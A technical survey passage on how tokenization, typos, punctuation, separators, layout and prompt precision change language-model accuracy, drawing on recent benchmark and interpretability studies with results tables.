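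Tokenizers usually treat the space before a word as part of that word, so " eggs", including the space, is one token. If a prompt ends with a space, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, and the model has to predict the next word without its usual space, which it rarely had to do in training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem, which arises whenever a prompt stops partway through the token that would naturally come next.

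*SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates the cause with a toy example. Suppose the vocabulary contains the tokens "A", "B" and "AB", and the training text consists of the strings AA, AB and BB in equal parts. The tokenizer always encodes AB as one token, so the only token that ever follows "A" is another "A". Given the prompt "A", the model will therefore assign B a probability of zero, even though half of the strings that begin with A continue with B.

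Much the same happens with ordinary words. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a text ending in "natural language processin" and found that the model assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" had always been a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" were good evidence that the word was not "processing".

Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition. When that start ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly 94% of the time. When it ended after a complete word but inside a token, accuracy fell to 15%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. Qwen3-32B made no errors on this task when used with ByteSampler, a method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) that accounts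 for all the token sequences that could cover the end of the prompt.

Most people who chat with a model in English will never run into this problem. English words have spaces between them, so a prompt that ends with a complete word normally ends at a token boundary. Chat software also puts special markers between the request and the reply, so the model doesn't have to continue the user's last word. The problem is more serious in code completion and in Chinese, where up to a quarter of word boundaries fall inside tokens.

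### The same text in different tokens

A typo changes both a word's letters and its tokens, and either change could confuse a model. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokens by changing how the text was split while leaving every letter in place. For example, " cat" is normally one token, but a program can feed it to the model as separate tokens for the space, "c", "a" and "t".

They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with two unusual ways of splitting the text into tokens. One randomly broke the normal tokens into smaller valid ones, and the other made every character its own token. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

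| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These models were trained on text split into tokens in one fixed way, so it is surprising that they could read other splits at all. On multiple-choice tests, however, the averages overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing also earns points. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% when the text was split at random, keeping 51% of its normal score. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model kept only about 28% of its advantage over guessing. Qwen-2.5 lost only 1.8 points on the same test.

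On average, all three models coped better with short-answer questions than with multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues think this is because models write their replies in normal tokens even when the prompt uses unusual ones. After a few words, the model has some normally tokenized text to build on.

The unusual tokens even helped on some tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B received its input as single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at matching a piece of code to a description. Single characters probably make the spelling easier for the model to use.

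For a model like Qwen-2.5, unusual tokens alone do limited damage, even when they affect every word in the prompt. A real typo is harder because the model must also infer which word the writer meant.

English may be an unusually easy case, because most tokenizers learn their merges from text that is mostly English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. When the text was split into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When it was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Llama's loss with random splits was about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the benchmarks differed.

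Models lost more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The 27 languages do not include the most extreme cases. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's normal tokens for them are already close to single characters, which leaves little to split.

### Why base models copy the errors

All the models in these comparisons were instruction-tuned. Base models react more strangely to unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 requests split into single-character tokens, and at most 32% of the words in the replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One model, asked for a recipe by someone who likes having visitors, replied that it was glad the person enjoyed "haviin gauests". The request contained no spelling mistakes, and the reply followed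 its content despite the garbled spelling.

Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B help explain this. In one, the model had to repeat a word given in unusual tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could usually identify the word. In the other, the model was given a misspelled word in normal tokens and the correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

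Both models could read the words but could hardly tell unusual tokens from real misspellings. A base model only continues the text, so it reasonably predicts more misspellings, because a text full of errors usually continues with errors. But an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose whatever the request looks like.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways to find which part of instruction tuning makes the difference. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. When they removed the layout that separates the request from the reply, the figure fell to 7%. When they kept the layout but filled it with ordinary passages cut in two, it was 18%. A plain layout with the labels "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the special chat markers. The model apparently has to learn that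 the reply is a separate turn and need not match the style of the request.

However, some tolerance develops before instruction tuning. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and compared its hidden states for programming prompts with those for the same prompts with typos or unusual tokens. As training went on, both changes moved the hidden states less in the early and middle layers, but the average shift in the last layer grew. After instruction tuning, the model also solved more programming problems from prompts split into unusual tokens. Its success with normal tokens rose sharply at the same stage, so that gain partly reflects better programming ability in general.

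### How the layers rebuild a word

If a model can repeat a word that arrives in pieces, something inside it must put the pieces together. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the completed word in the hidden states of Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. They used a technique called the logit lens, which compares a hidden state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary:

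$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h^{(\ell)})$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and each row of $E$ is the vector the model starts from when it reads a given token. If the row for "cats" scores highest, the hidden state resembles the vector the model would have started from had it received "cats" as a single token. Kaplan and colleagues used this input table because they wanted to know which word the model had just read, whereas the logit lens normally uses the output table to show which word the model is about to predict.

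In an experiment on Llama2-7B, researchers split single-token words into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and examined the hidden state of the last piece. At layer 15, its closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. The model recovered misspelled words far less reliably. When the researchers inserted, deleted or swapped letters, the closest match at the best layer was the correctly spelled word in only about 40% of cases, though for 66% of the words it was the closest match in at least one layer.

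The rebuilding seems to take two steps. In the first two or three layers, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Over the following layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, add a vector close to that of the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted those additions, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of other feed-forward additions had little effect.

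The deletions also affected the model's answers. Llama2-7B correctly named a country's capital 88% of the time when the country's name was split into two pieces. Accuracy fell to 41% when Kaplan and colleagues deleted the additions that matched the country's name, compared with 74% when they deleted random ones. So the model uses the rebuilt word, at least for this kind of question.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models text cut into single characters. They counted a word or word fragment as recovered if its normal token was among the five closest matches at any position in the text. Accuracy dropped sharply when they subtracted the part of the hidden states that pointed towards those tokens, starting in the early layers. Doing the same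 only in later layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Blocking attention in the first five layers between the characters of a word reduced recovery.

But the amount a model recovers doesn't predict how well it copes. On four question-answering benchmarks, Yang and colleagues got these results:

| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost with single characters |
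|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5 to 7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3 to 9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8 to 35.8 points |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of its tokens in the early layers and most of the rest too late to be useful. Another possibility is that Qwen represents whole words in a form the logit lens cannot detect. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which also describes an early two-step process, acknowledges a similar limit in its own method, which counts a word as rebuilt only if the hidden state resembles the one the model computes for the same word as a single token. The method therefore cannot test rare words, technical terms and many names, which never have their own token, although rebuilding may matter most for these words.

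### Looking for the parts that handle typos

Putting pieces together is not the same as correcting a spelling. Tsuji and colleagues tried to find the neurons, single units in the feed-forward networks, that respond to wrong letters in particular. They gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". Each definition had three versions. One was normal, one contained a typo, and one had the correct spelling cut into as many tokens as the version with the typo. They then scored every neuron $n$ with

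$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\bigl(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\bigr)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation. A neuron that reacts to any broken word gets a low score, because it is also active on the correctly spelled version in pieces.

Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers, where a model draws on wider context. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the late ones. Switching off the typo neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reduced its accuracy on definitions with typos from 86% to 73%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

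The name "typo neurons" suggests more than the evidence supports, though. Switching them off also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, a slightly larger loss than on misspelled ones, so these neurons evidently matter for any text. Their activity also doesn't show that they repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a neuron that corrects a typo from one that the typo disrupts.

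The evidence for attention heads that specialise in typos is weaker still. Tsuji and colleagues selected the heads whose attention patterns changed most when a typo appeared. Most of these heads spread their attention more widely. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, switching them off lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but switching off random heads lowered it to 33%. The supposed typo heads mattered more than random ones only in the smallest model.

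A model can only correct a spelling if it has some information about the letters. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested how much of this information is in Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states. They trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the hidden state of a string's last token, how many times each letter or symbol occurred in the whole string. The probes did poorly on the model's starting vectors and much better after two or three layers, which is also when attention gathers the pieces of a word.

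The probes recovered characters best from normal words and symbol sequences, less well from words with typos, and worst from random letters. A misspelled word thus leaves the model with less usable information about its letters than a correct one, even though the letters matter most when a word is misspelled. For typos and random letters, the probes improved again after about layer 20. That may reflect a second attempt at working out the string, but probes can't show whether the model uses the information they recover.

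Hou and colleagues also asked models to repair damaged text. They replaced letters with similar-looking characters, as in the errors that scanning software makes, and asked for the original. GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts exactly, GPT-4 79%, and Qwen-2.5-32B only 12%. Exact restoration is a harsh standard for a long text, though. Qwen-2.5-32B still averaged 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, so most of its failures were close to the original. GPT-5 also used about 7,700 tokens per text to get its better result, compared with about 330 for GPT-4.

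### Typos inside Korean syllables

Typos are harder to repair in Korean. Its letters, called jamo, combine into blocks that each stand for a syllable. The block 감 (gam), for example, contains ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m). People type the letters one at a time, so a typo changes the letters inside a block. Dropping the last letter of the first block in 감기 (gamgi, "a cold") gives 가기 (gagi, "going"), which is also a correctly spelled word. Typing the letters in the wrong order splits the block into separate letters.

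Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added such errors to the 35,030 questions of KMMLU, a four-option benchmark from Korean examinations. They replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, dropped final consonants, repeated letters, reordered letters or deleted spaces. Each type of error affected 5% to 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces when the error was a deleted space. They left the answer options unchanged. They tested two versions of EXAONE-3.5, with 2.4 and 7.8 billion parameters, along with A.X-3.1-Light and Qwen3-4B, and later added Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

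Accuracy fell steadily as errors became more frequent. At the highest error rate, the most damaging type of error lowered accuracy by 10.0 points for EXAONE-7.8B and 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B. Larger models were not clearly more robust. Averaged over all five rates, reordered letters lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the larger EXAONE model and 3.5 points for the smaller one, and errors inside syllables also lowered the scores of the two much larger models.

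Deleted spaces were the least harmful error, lowering the four main models' average scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. They were also the most common when Lee and Lee compared their categories with a collection of about 730,000 real Korean input errors, accounting for half of them. Errors inside syllables were frequent too, but a text with a quarter of its syllables wrong is much messier than most people's typing.

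Correcting the questions first did not reliably help. A Korean grammar-correction model, KoGEC, fixed some loose letters but missed many errors that looked valid. In one heavily damaged question, it dropped the word for "accounting", so a question about accounting information became one about information in general. KoGEC lowered the accuracy of all four models on questions with replaced letters.

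Warning the models in the prompt that the question might contain typos worked little better. It slightly raised A.X-3.1-Light's scores, including on clean questions, but lowered Qwen3-4B's scores on every type of error. On HRM8K, a Korean mathematics benchmark, it cut Qwen3-4B's score on clean questions from 34% to 18%, a far larger loss than the typos caused.

### Whether typos produce a state of their own

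Lee and Lee also asked what the errors do to a model's hidden states. A typo might simply make a question harder and leave the model in the same state as a clean question that it gets wrong. To test this, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over different groups of questions and computed two directions:

$$d_{\text{wrong}} = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}, \qquad d_{\text{typo}} = \mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$$

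Here $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ are the averages for clean questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly, and $\mu_{\text{typo}}$ is the average for questions with typos. Lee and Lee found that typos moved the hidden states in a different direction from ordinary failure, whether or not the model then answered correctly. The two directions would have roughly coincided if typos only caused ordinary failure.

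Two measured averages almost always differ, so a stronger test is whether the difference is consistent enough to identify typos that weren't used to find it. Lee and Lee trained a probe on three of the four types of error inside syllables, using 176 general-knowledge questions, and tested it on the fourth type in KMMLU. Given one question with typos and one without, the probe would score the one with typos higher 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When only 5% of syllables contained errors, the figure was still 79% to 85%.

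So different typos share a signal. The probe also worked on dropped final consonants, which always leave a well-formed syllable, so it wasn't merely detecting loose letters. But it may have been detecting unusual tokens rather than misspellings. Lee and Lee didn't test correctly spelled words cut into unusual pieces, as Tsuji and colleagues did. Llama-3.1-8B was poor at distinguishing such words from misspelled ones, so the alternative is plausible. It would also explain why deleted spaces, which barely affected accuracy, produced only a weak signal in the hidden states.

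Lee and Lee used the signal for a remedy they call TACoT (Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought). If the probe indicates a likely typo in a question, the model reasons in writing before it answers. Otherwise it answers directly. The table compares TACoT with answering every question directly and with reasoning about every question. The figures are percentages of correct answers on KMMLU, and those for typos are averages over the four types of error inside syllables.

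| Model | Clean, direct | Typos, direct | Clean, always reasoning | Typos, always reasoning | Typos, TACoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2 | 43.4 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

Reasoning improved the answers to both clean and damaged questions, but in three of the four models it widened the gap between them. For Qwen3-4B, the gap grew from 3.3 points to 5.2. On the mathematics benchmark, the gap also widened in three of the four models. GPT-5.4 also lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning than without. Reasoning makes up for some of the lost points, but it doesn't make the models less sensitive to typos.

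TACoT's main benefit is therefore that it produced about 37% fewer output tokens than reasoning about every question. Selecting questions with the probe also worked better than selecting them at random. Lee and Lee compared the two methods by sending the same number of questions to the reasoning step, using only questions that all four models answered correctly without added typos. The probe's selections gained up to 2.3 points over random ones at the highest error rate, but almost nothing at the lowest.

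## Punctuation, layout and the precision of the prompt

Some of the largest recorded effects of surface changes come from edits as small as a different comma, bracket or line break. Unlike typos, these edits usually leave every word intact, and a person filling in a form would hardly notice whether the last box was labelled "Answer:" or "ANSWER -". Many of the prompts used to measure these effects barely explained the task, so the models may have relied on punctuation because they had little other information.

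### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which generates many layouts of one prompt and looks for the best and the worst. A small grammar defines which layouts are equivalent. Its basic unit is a field:

$$\text{field} = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

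Here $d$ is a label such as "Passage", $f$ sets its capitalization, $s$ is a separator such as a colon and a space, and the last part is the text. A connector, such as a line break, joins one field to the next. Equivalent layouts have the same structure and labels and differ only in capitalization, separators and connectors. For example, three capitalization styles, four separators and five connectors give 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 equivalent layouts. The grammar also covers lists of answer options, which can be marked with letters or Roman numerals in different kinds of brackets.

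The spread for a task is the difference in accuracy between its best and worst layouts. Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs, so Sclar and colleagues treat the search like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The program counts right and wrong answers for each layout and draws a random accuracy that is plausible given those counts. It tests the layout with the highest draw on the next 20 questions, updates the counts and repeats. Half the runs are used to find the best layout, and the other half to find the worst by testing the layout with the lowest draw each time. With 51,200 runs, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among the layouts came within 4 points.

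Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in most prompts. Across ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. The best-known figure, 76 points, is an extreme case, the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B. In a search over 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points and the largest 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 6.4 and 56.2 for GPT-3.5.

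In a task with four possible answers, a single edit that removed the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the answers were evenly distributed, so the colons probably led the model to favour particular wrong answers. The effect depends partly on how the answers are scored. About 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points when the software compared the start of the reply with the correct answer, but only 11% did when it compared the probabilities of the options.

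There seems to be no general recipe for a good layout. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three layouts, each one edit away from the last, to see whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected by chance, since two of the six possible orders of three numbers rise or fall steadily. If one edit helps, the next is therefore as likely to completely undo the gain as to add to it.

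A layout that suits one model may not suit another, because models' accuracies across layouts correlate only weakly. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with a different layout. A benchmark with one fixed layout can therefore favour a model by accident.

### One character between the examples

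Researchers often put several solved examples in a prompt before the question, with a separator between each example and the next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma, "#" and "!", without changing the examples or the question. They tested four downloadable instruction-tuned models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and tested GPT-4o only on MMLU. All five models date from 2024.

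The table shows the gap in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst separators. To reduce the gap, Su and colleagues also tried naming the separator in the prompt for three of the models. The number after an arrow is the gap with that change.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
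| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | | |

(Su and colleagues' summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score, for the dollar sign.)

The gaps were large on MMLU for every model and mostly small on ARC-Challenge. The larger Llama model was more accurate than the smaller one but not reliably more stable. In a test where models sorted banking requests into categories with meaningless names, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the solved examples. A large effect remained with up to ten examples.

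Some of the gaps come from one or two separators with unusually low scores. Gemma scored between 79% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the 30 separators, but 65% with the question mark. GPT-4o scored 33% with the question mark and 49% with the colon, and without those two its gap shrinks from 45.6 points to 17.6. The question mark was the worst separator in 6 of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark. It is perhaps not a neutral separator, because a question mark after a solved example suggests that something still needs an answer. Software searched GPT-4o's written replies for an answer letter, so answers it missed may account for part of the drop.

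Changing the separator can put any model in the lead, as Su and colleagues write, but only if each model gets a different separator. When all three small models used the same separator on MMLU, Qwen came first 25 times, Gemma 5 times and Llama-3.1-8B never in their full results. The choice of separator can still change which model scores higher when two are close, since Gemma beat Qwen with a line break and lost to it with an exclamation mark.

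Su and colleagues studied what the separator changes inside a model, using a task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to look up one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output by removing parts and measuring the difference. The correct key had 25% more influence with line breaks than with spaces. They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant text. The measurement fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because any model that finds the right key will depend on that key more than one that doesn't.

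### Which fixes helped

Choosing a better separator was the simplest remedy. Line breaks and exclamation marks did well across models, and line breaks raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy 12.2 points above its average over all separators. Line breaks are common in instruction-tuning data, which may be why they work.

Su and colleagues also added a line to the prompt like "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by '#'". This raised average accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B gained 25.6 points on CommonsenseQA and Llama-3.1-8B gained 27.9, while Qwen gained 14.2 points on MMLU. But the gap between separators narrowed in only five of the nine cases and widened in the other four, as the table shows. Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly on CommonsenseQA with most separators but only slightly with the underscore, so its gap grew from 29 to 46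 points.

The largest gains may have little to do with the separator. MMLU prompts already had a line introducing the questions, and Su and colleagues replaced it with one that also named the separator. The instructions for reproducing the CommonsenseQA test add such a line where the original prompt apparently had none. The added line also identified the text as multiple-choice questions with answers, which could have helped the model regardless of the separator.

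A third remedy, fine-tuning a model on text with random separators, brought no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data when Su and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-3B. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between separators was only 1 to 2 points on each benchmark, so there was almost no sensitivity left to remove. The experiment therefore can't show whether this kind of training works.

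### Markdown, JSON and plain text

Developers also choose a format for longer material such as instructions, tables and checklists. Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols like "#" and "-", while JSON and YAML store information as labelled values. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) compared these three formats and plain text on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to a summary in *PromptResponse* (2026), the format significantly affected performance, no format was best in every case, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5.

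Newer models show smaller differences on average. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested agents that work with files. Their average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, a compact format that saves tokens. The difference was not statistically significant. Some individual models showed larger differences. The gap between the best and worst formats was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 12.2 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 10 or more for the open-weight models. The smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance, because the best and worst scores nearly always differ even when the format has no effect.

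A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) gave ten models a checklist for assessing how scientific reviews report their methods. The models performed comparably across different structured formats of the checklist, though the test used only ten reviews.

Asking for the reply in a particular format is a different kind of edit, because it changes what the model has to produce. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) added requests such as "Reply with JSON only" to prompts that asked for a single word, and found that the models' answers became less varied. A developer who changes the reply format may therefore also change the content of the answers.

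### When the prompt leaves the task open

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that a prompt influences which task the model infers. If the prompt leaves the task or the form of the answer open, the model has to infer it from whatever cues there are, including punctuation and layout. Stating both should make those cues matter less.

The size of the effect depends on how close the competing answers are. Suppose a prompt contains only the film review "The plot drags", and researchers compare the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" as the next word. The ratio between them depends on the difference between the scores $z$ that the model gives the two words:

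$$\log\frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{positive})} = z_{\text{negative}} - z_{\text{positive}}$$

The most likely continuation may well be another sentence of the review, so both words are unlikely. Say their probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0002, a difference of 0.41 in natural log probability. With a clear instruction to choose one of the two words, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.05, a difference of 2.89. A new line break that moves the scores by 0.5 towards "positive" would reverse the first verdict but not the second. A vague prompt is risky because it does little to make either word more likely than the other. Low probabilities alone don't create this risk, since 0.0009 and 0.00005 would also differ by 2.89.

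Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. For each of seven datasets, they compared ten minimal prompts from earlier studies with ten clear ones, most of them based on prompts in related work. They ran both sets on base and instruction-tuned versions of five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. The clear prompts raised average accuracy by only 3%, so their main benefit was stability.

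The minimal prompts were fragile because they left the possible answers with very low probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B gave these answers probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$ after minimal prompts, and much higher ones after clear instructions. Prompts with higher answer probabilities also tended to produce better accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.34 for LLaMA-2-13B.

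Pecher and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states to see whether they already contained the correct answer. For the simpler classification tasks, the probes did almost as well after minimal prompts as after clear ones, so the information was in the hidden states but missing from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the probes were about 10% less accurate after minimal prompts. A minimal prompt can therefore affect how the model processes the question as well as the form of its answer.

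Clear instructions did not always help. They lowered every model's accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and two of the Llama models did worse with them on all three classification datasets. Adding two solved examples per category was the most reliable remedy, especially for instruction-tuned models.

The comparison may also understate how sensitive models are to changes in clear prompts. When Pecher and colleagues couldn't find ten different prompts for a dataset, they had GPT-4o write more from existing examples, and this happened mostly for the clear prompts. If the clear prompts were more alike than the minimal ones, accuracy would vary less for that reason alone. The experiment supports the idea that precision reduces sensitivity, but because every prompt was a complete rewording, it doesn't test whether a precise prompt prevents a single comma from affecting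 accuracy.

### Requirements that nobody stated

A prompt can name the task and the answer format but still omit much of what its writer wants. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might need to mention visas or warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its job, and software or another language model checked the replies against all twenty.

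GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement less often when the prompt omitted it, with an average drop of 22.6%. In 41.1% of cases, they still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did well on unstated format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but poorly on those that apply only in certain situations, such as the weather warning.

How well a model met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. After Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicting requirements, accuracy on a requirement had a standard deviation of 7.9% across prompts when it was unstated and 0.8% when it was stated. The prompts differed in which other requirements they included, so these weren't surface changes, but the result fits the same explanation that when a prompt leaves a choice open, the rest of the prompt can determine it.

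A model update can also change these unstated choices. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write it than the May 2024 version. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, large drops in how often the model met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

But models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt states many of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Precision therefore helps most where the model would otherwise guess wrongly, and adding rules it already follows can make it miss more important ones.

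### Predicting which rewordings fail

If vague wording were the whole problem, it should be possible to spot a bad prompt before running it. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, built the PromptSET dataset to test this. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA and had Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo write nine rewordings of each. They then ran every version and tested how well several methods could predict which ones the model would answer correctly.

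A small rewording can make a question less precise. In one example, Llama failed when "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". It replied "Sudan's confluence" instead of the expected answer, Khartoum. The new wording no longer asks for a city, so a person might also have given a different answer.

The predictions were poor. On TriviaQA, the best method was right about 66% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 52 to 55% of the time, since the published scores imply that the models answered 45 to 48% of these prompts correctly. On HotpotQA, the best method was right 71% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time, since the models answered only about 11% of those prompts correctly. Llama greatly overestimated its own accuracy, predicting that it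 would answer almost every prompt correctly.

A method could score well on this test without predicting prompt sensitivity, just by recognising questions so hard that the model fails them in every wording. Razavi and colleagues did find that models were more likely to answer correctly when the rewording was closer to the original. They suggest that the models may have seen the original questions in training. Another possibility is that distant rewordings more often change the question, as the Nile example does.

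### Texts that people also dispute

Sometimes a text is unclear even when the instructions are clear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech contains moral rhetoric. Three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each study. Seven open-weight models then labelled the same texts under 64 prompts, which Nakamura and colleagues made by including or omitting six components, such as the definition of the topic, the classification rules and an assigned role.

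They measured how much a model's label for one text depended on the prompt with

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the 64 prompts that produced a "yes". The score is 0 if every prompt gives the same label and 0.5 if the prompts split evenly. If 60 prompts lead to "yes" and 4 to "no", it is about 0.12.

The table combines all 14 studies. The three students agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts and split on the other 395. The last column estimates how much of each model's total disagreement would remain if the split texts were as stable as the agreed ones. The estimate comes from the published averages and the number of texts in each group.

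| Model | Students agreed | Students split | Disagreement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.047 | 0.173 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.038 | 0.119 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.054 | 0.141 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.095 | 0.217 | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.064 | 0.141 | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.082 | 0.176 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.184 | all |

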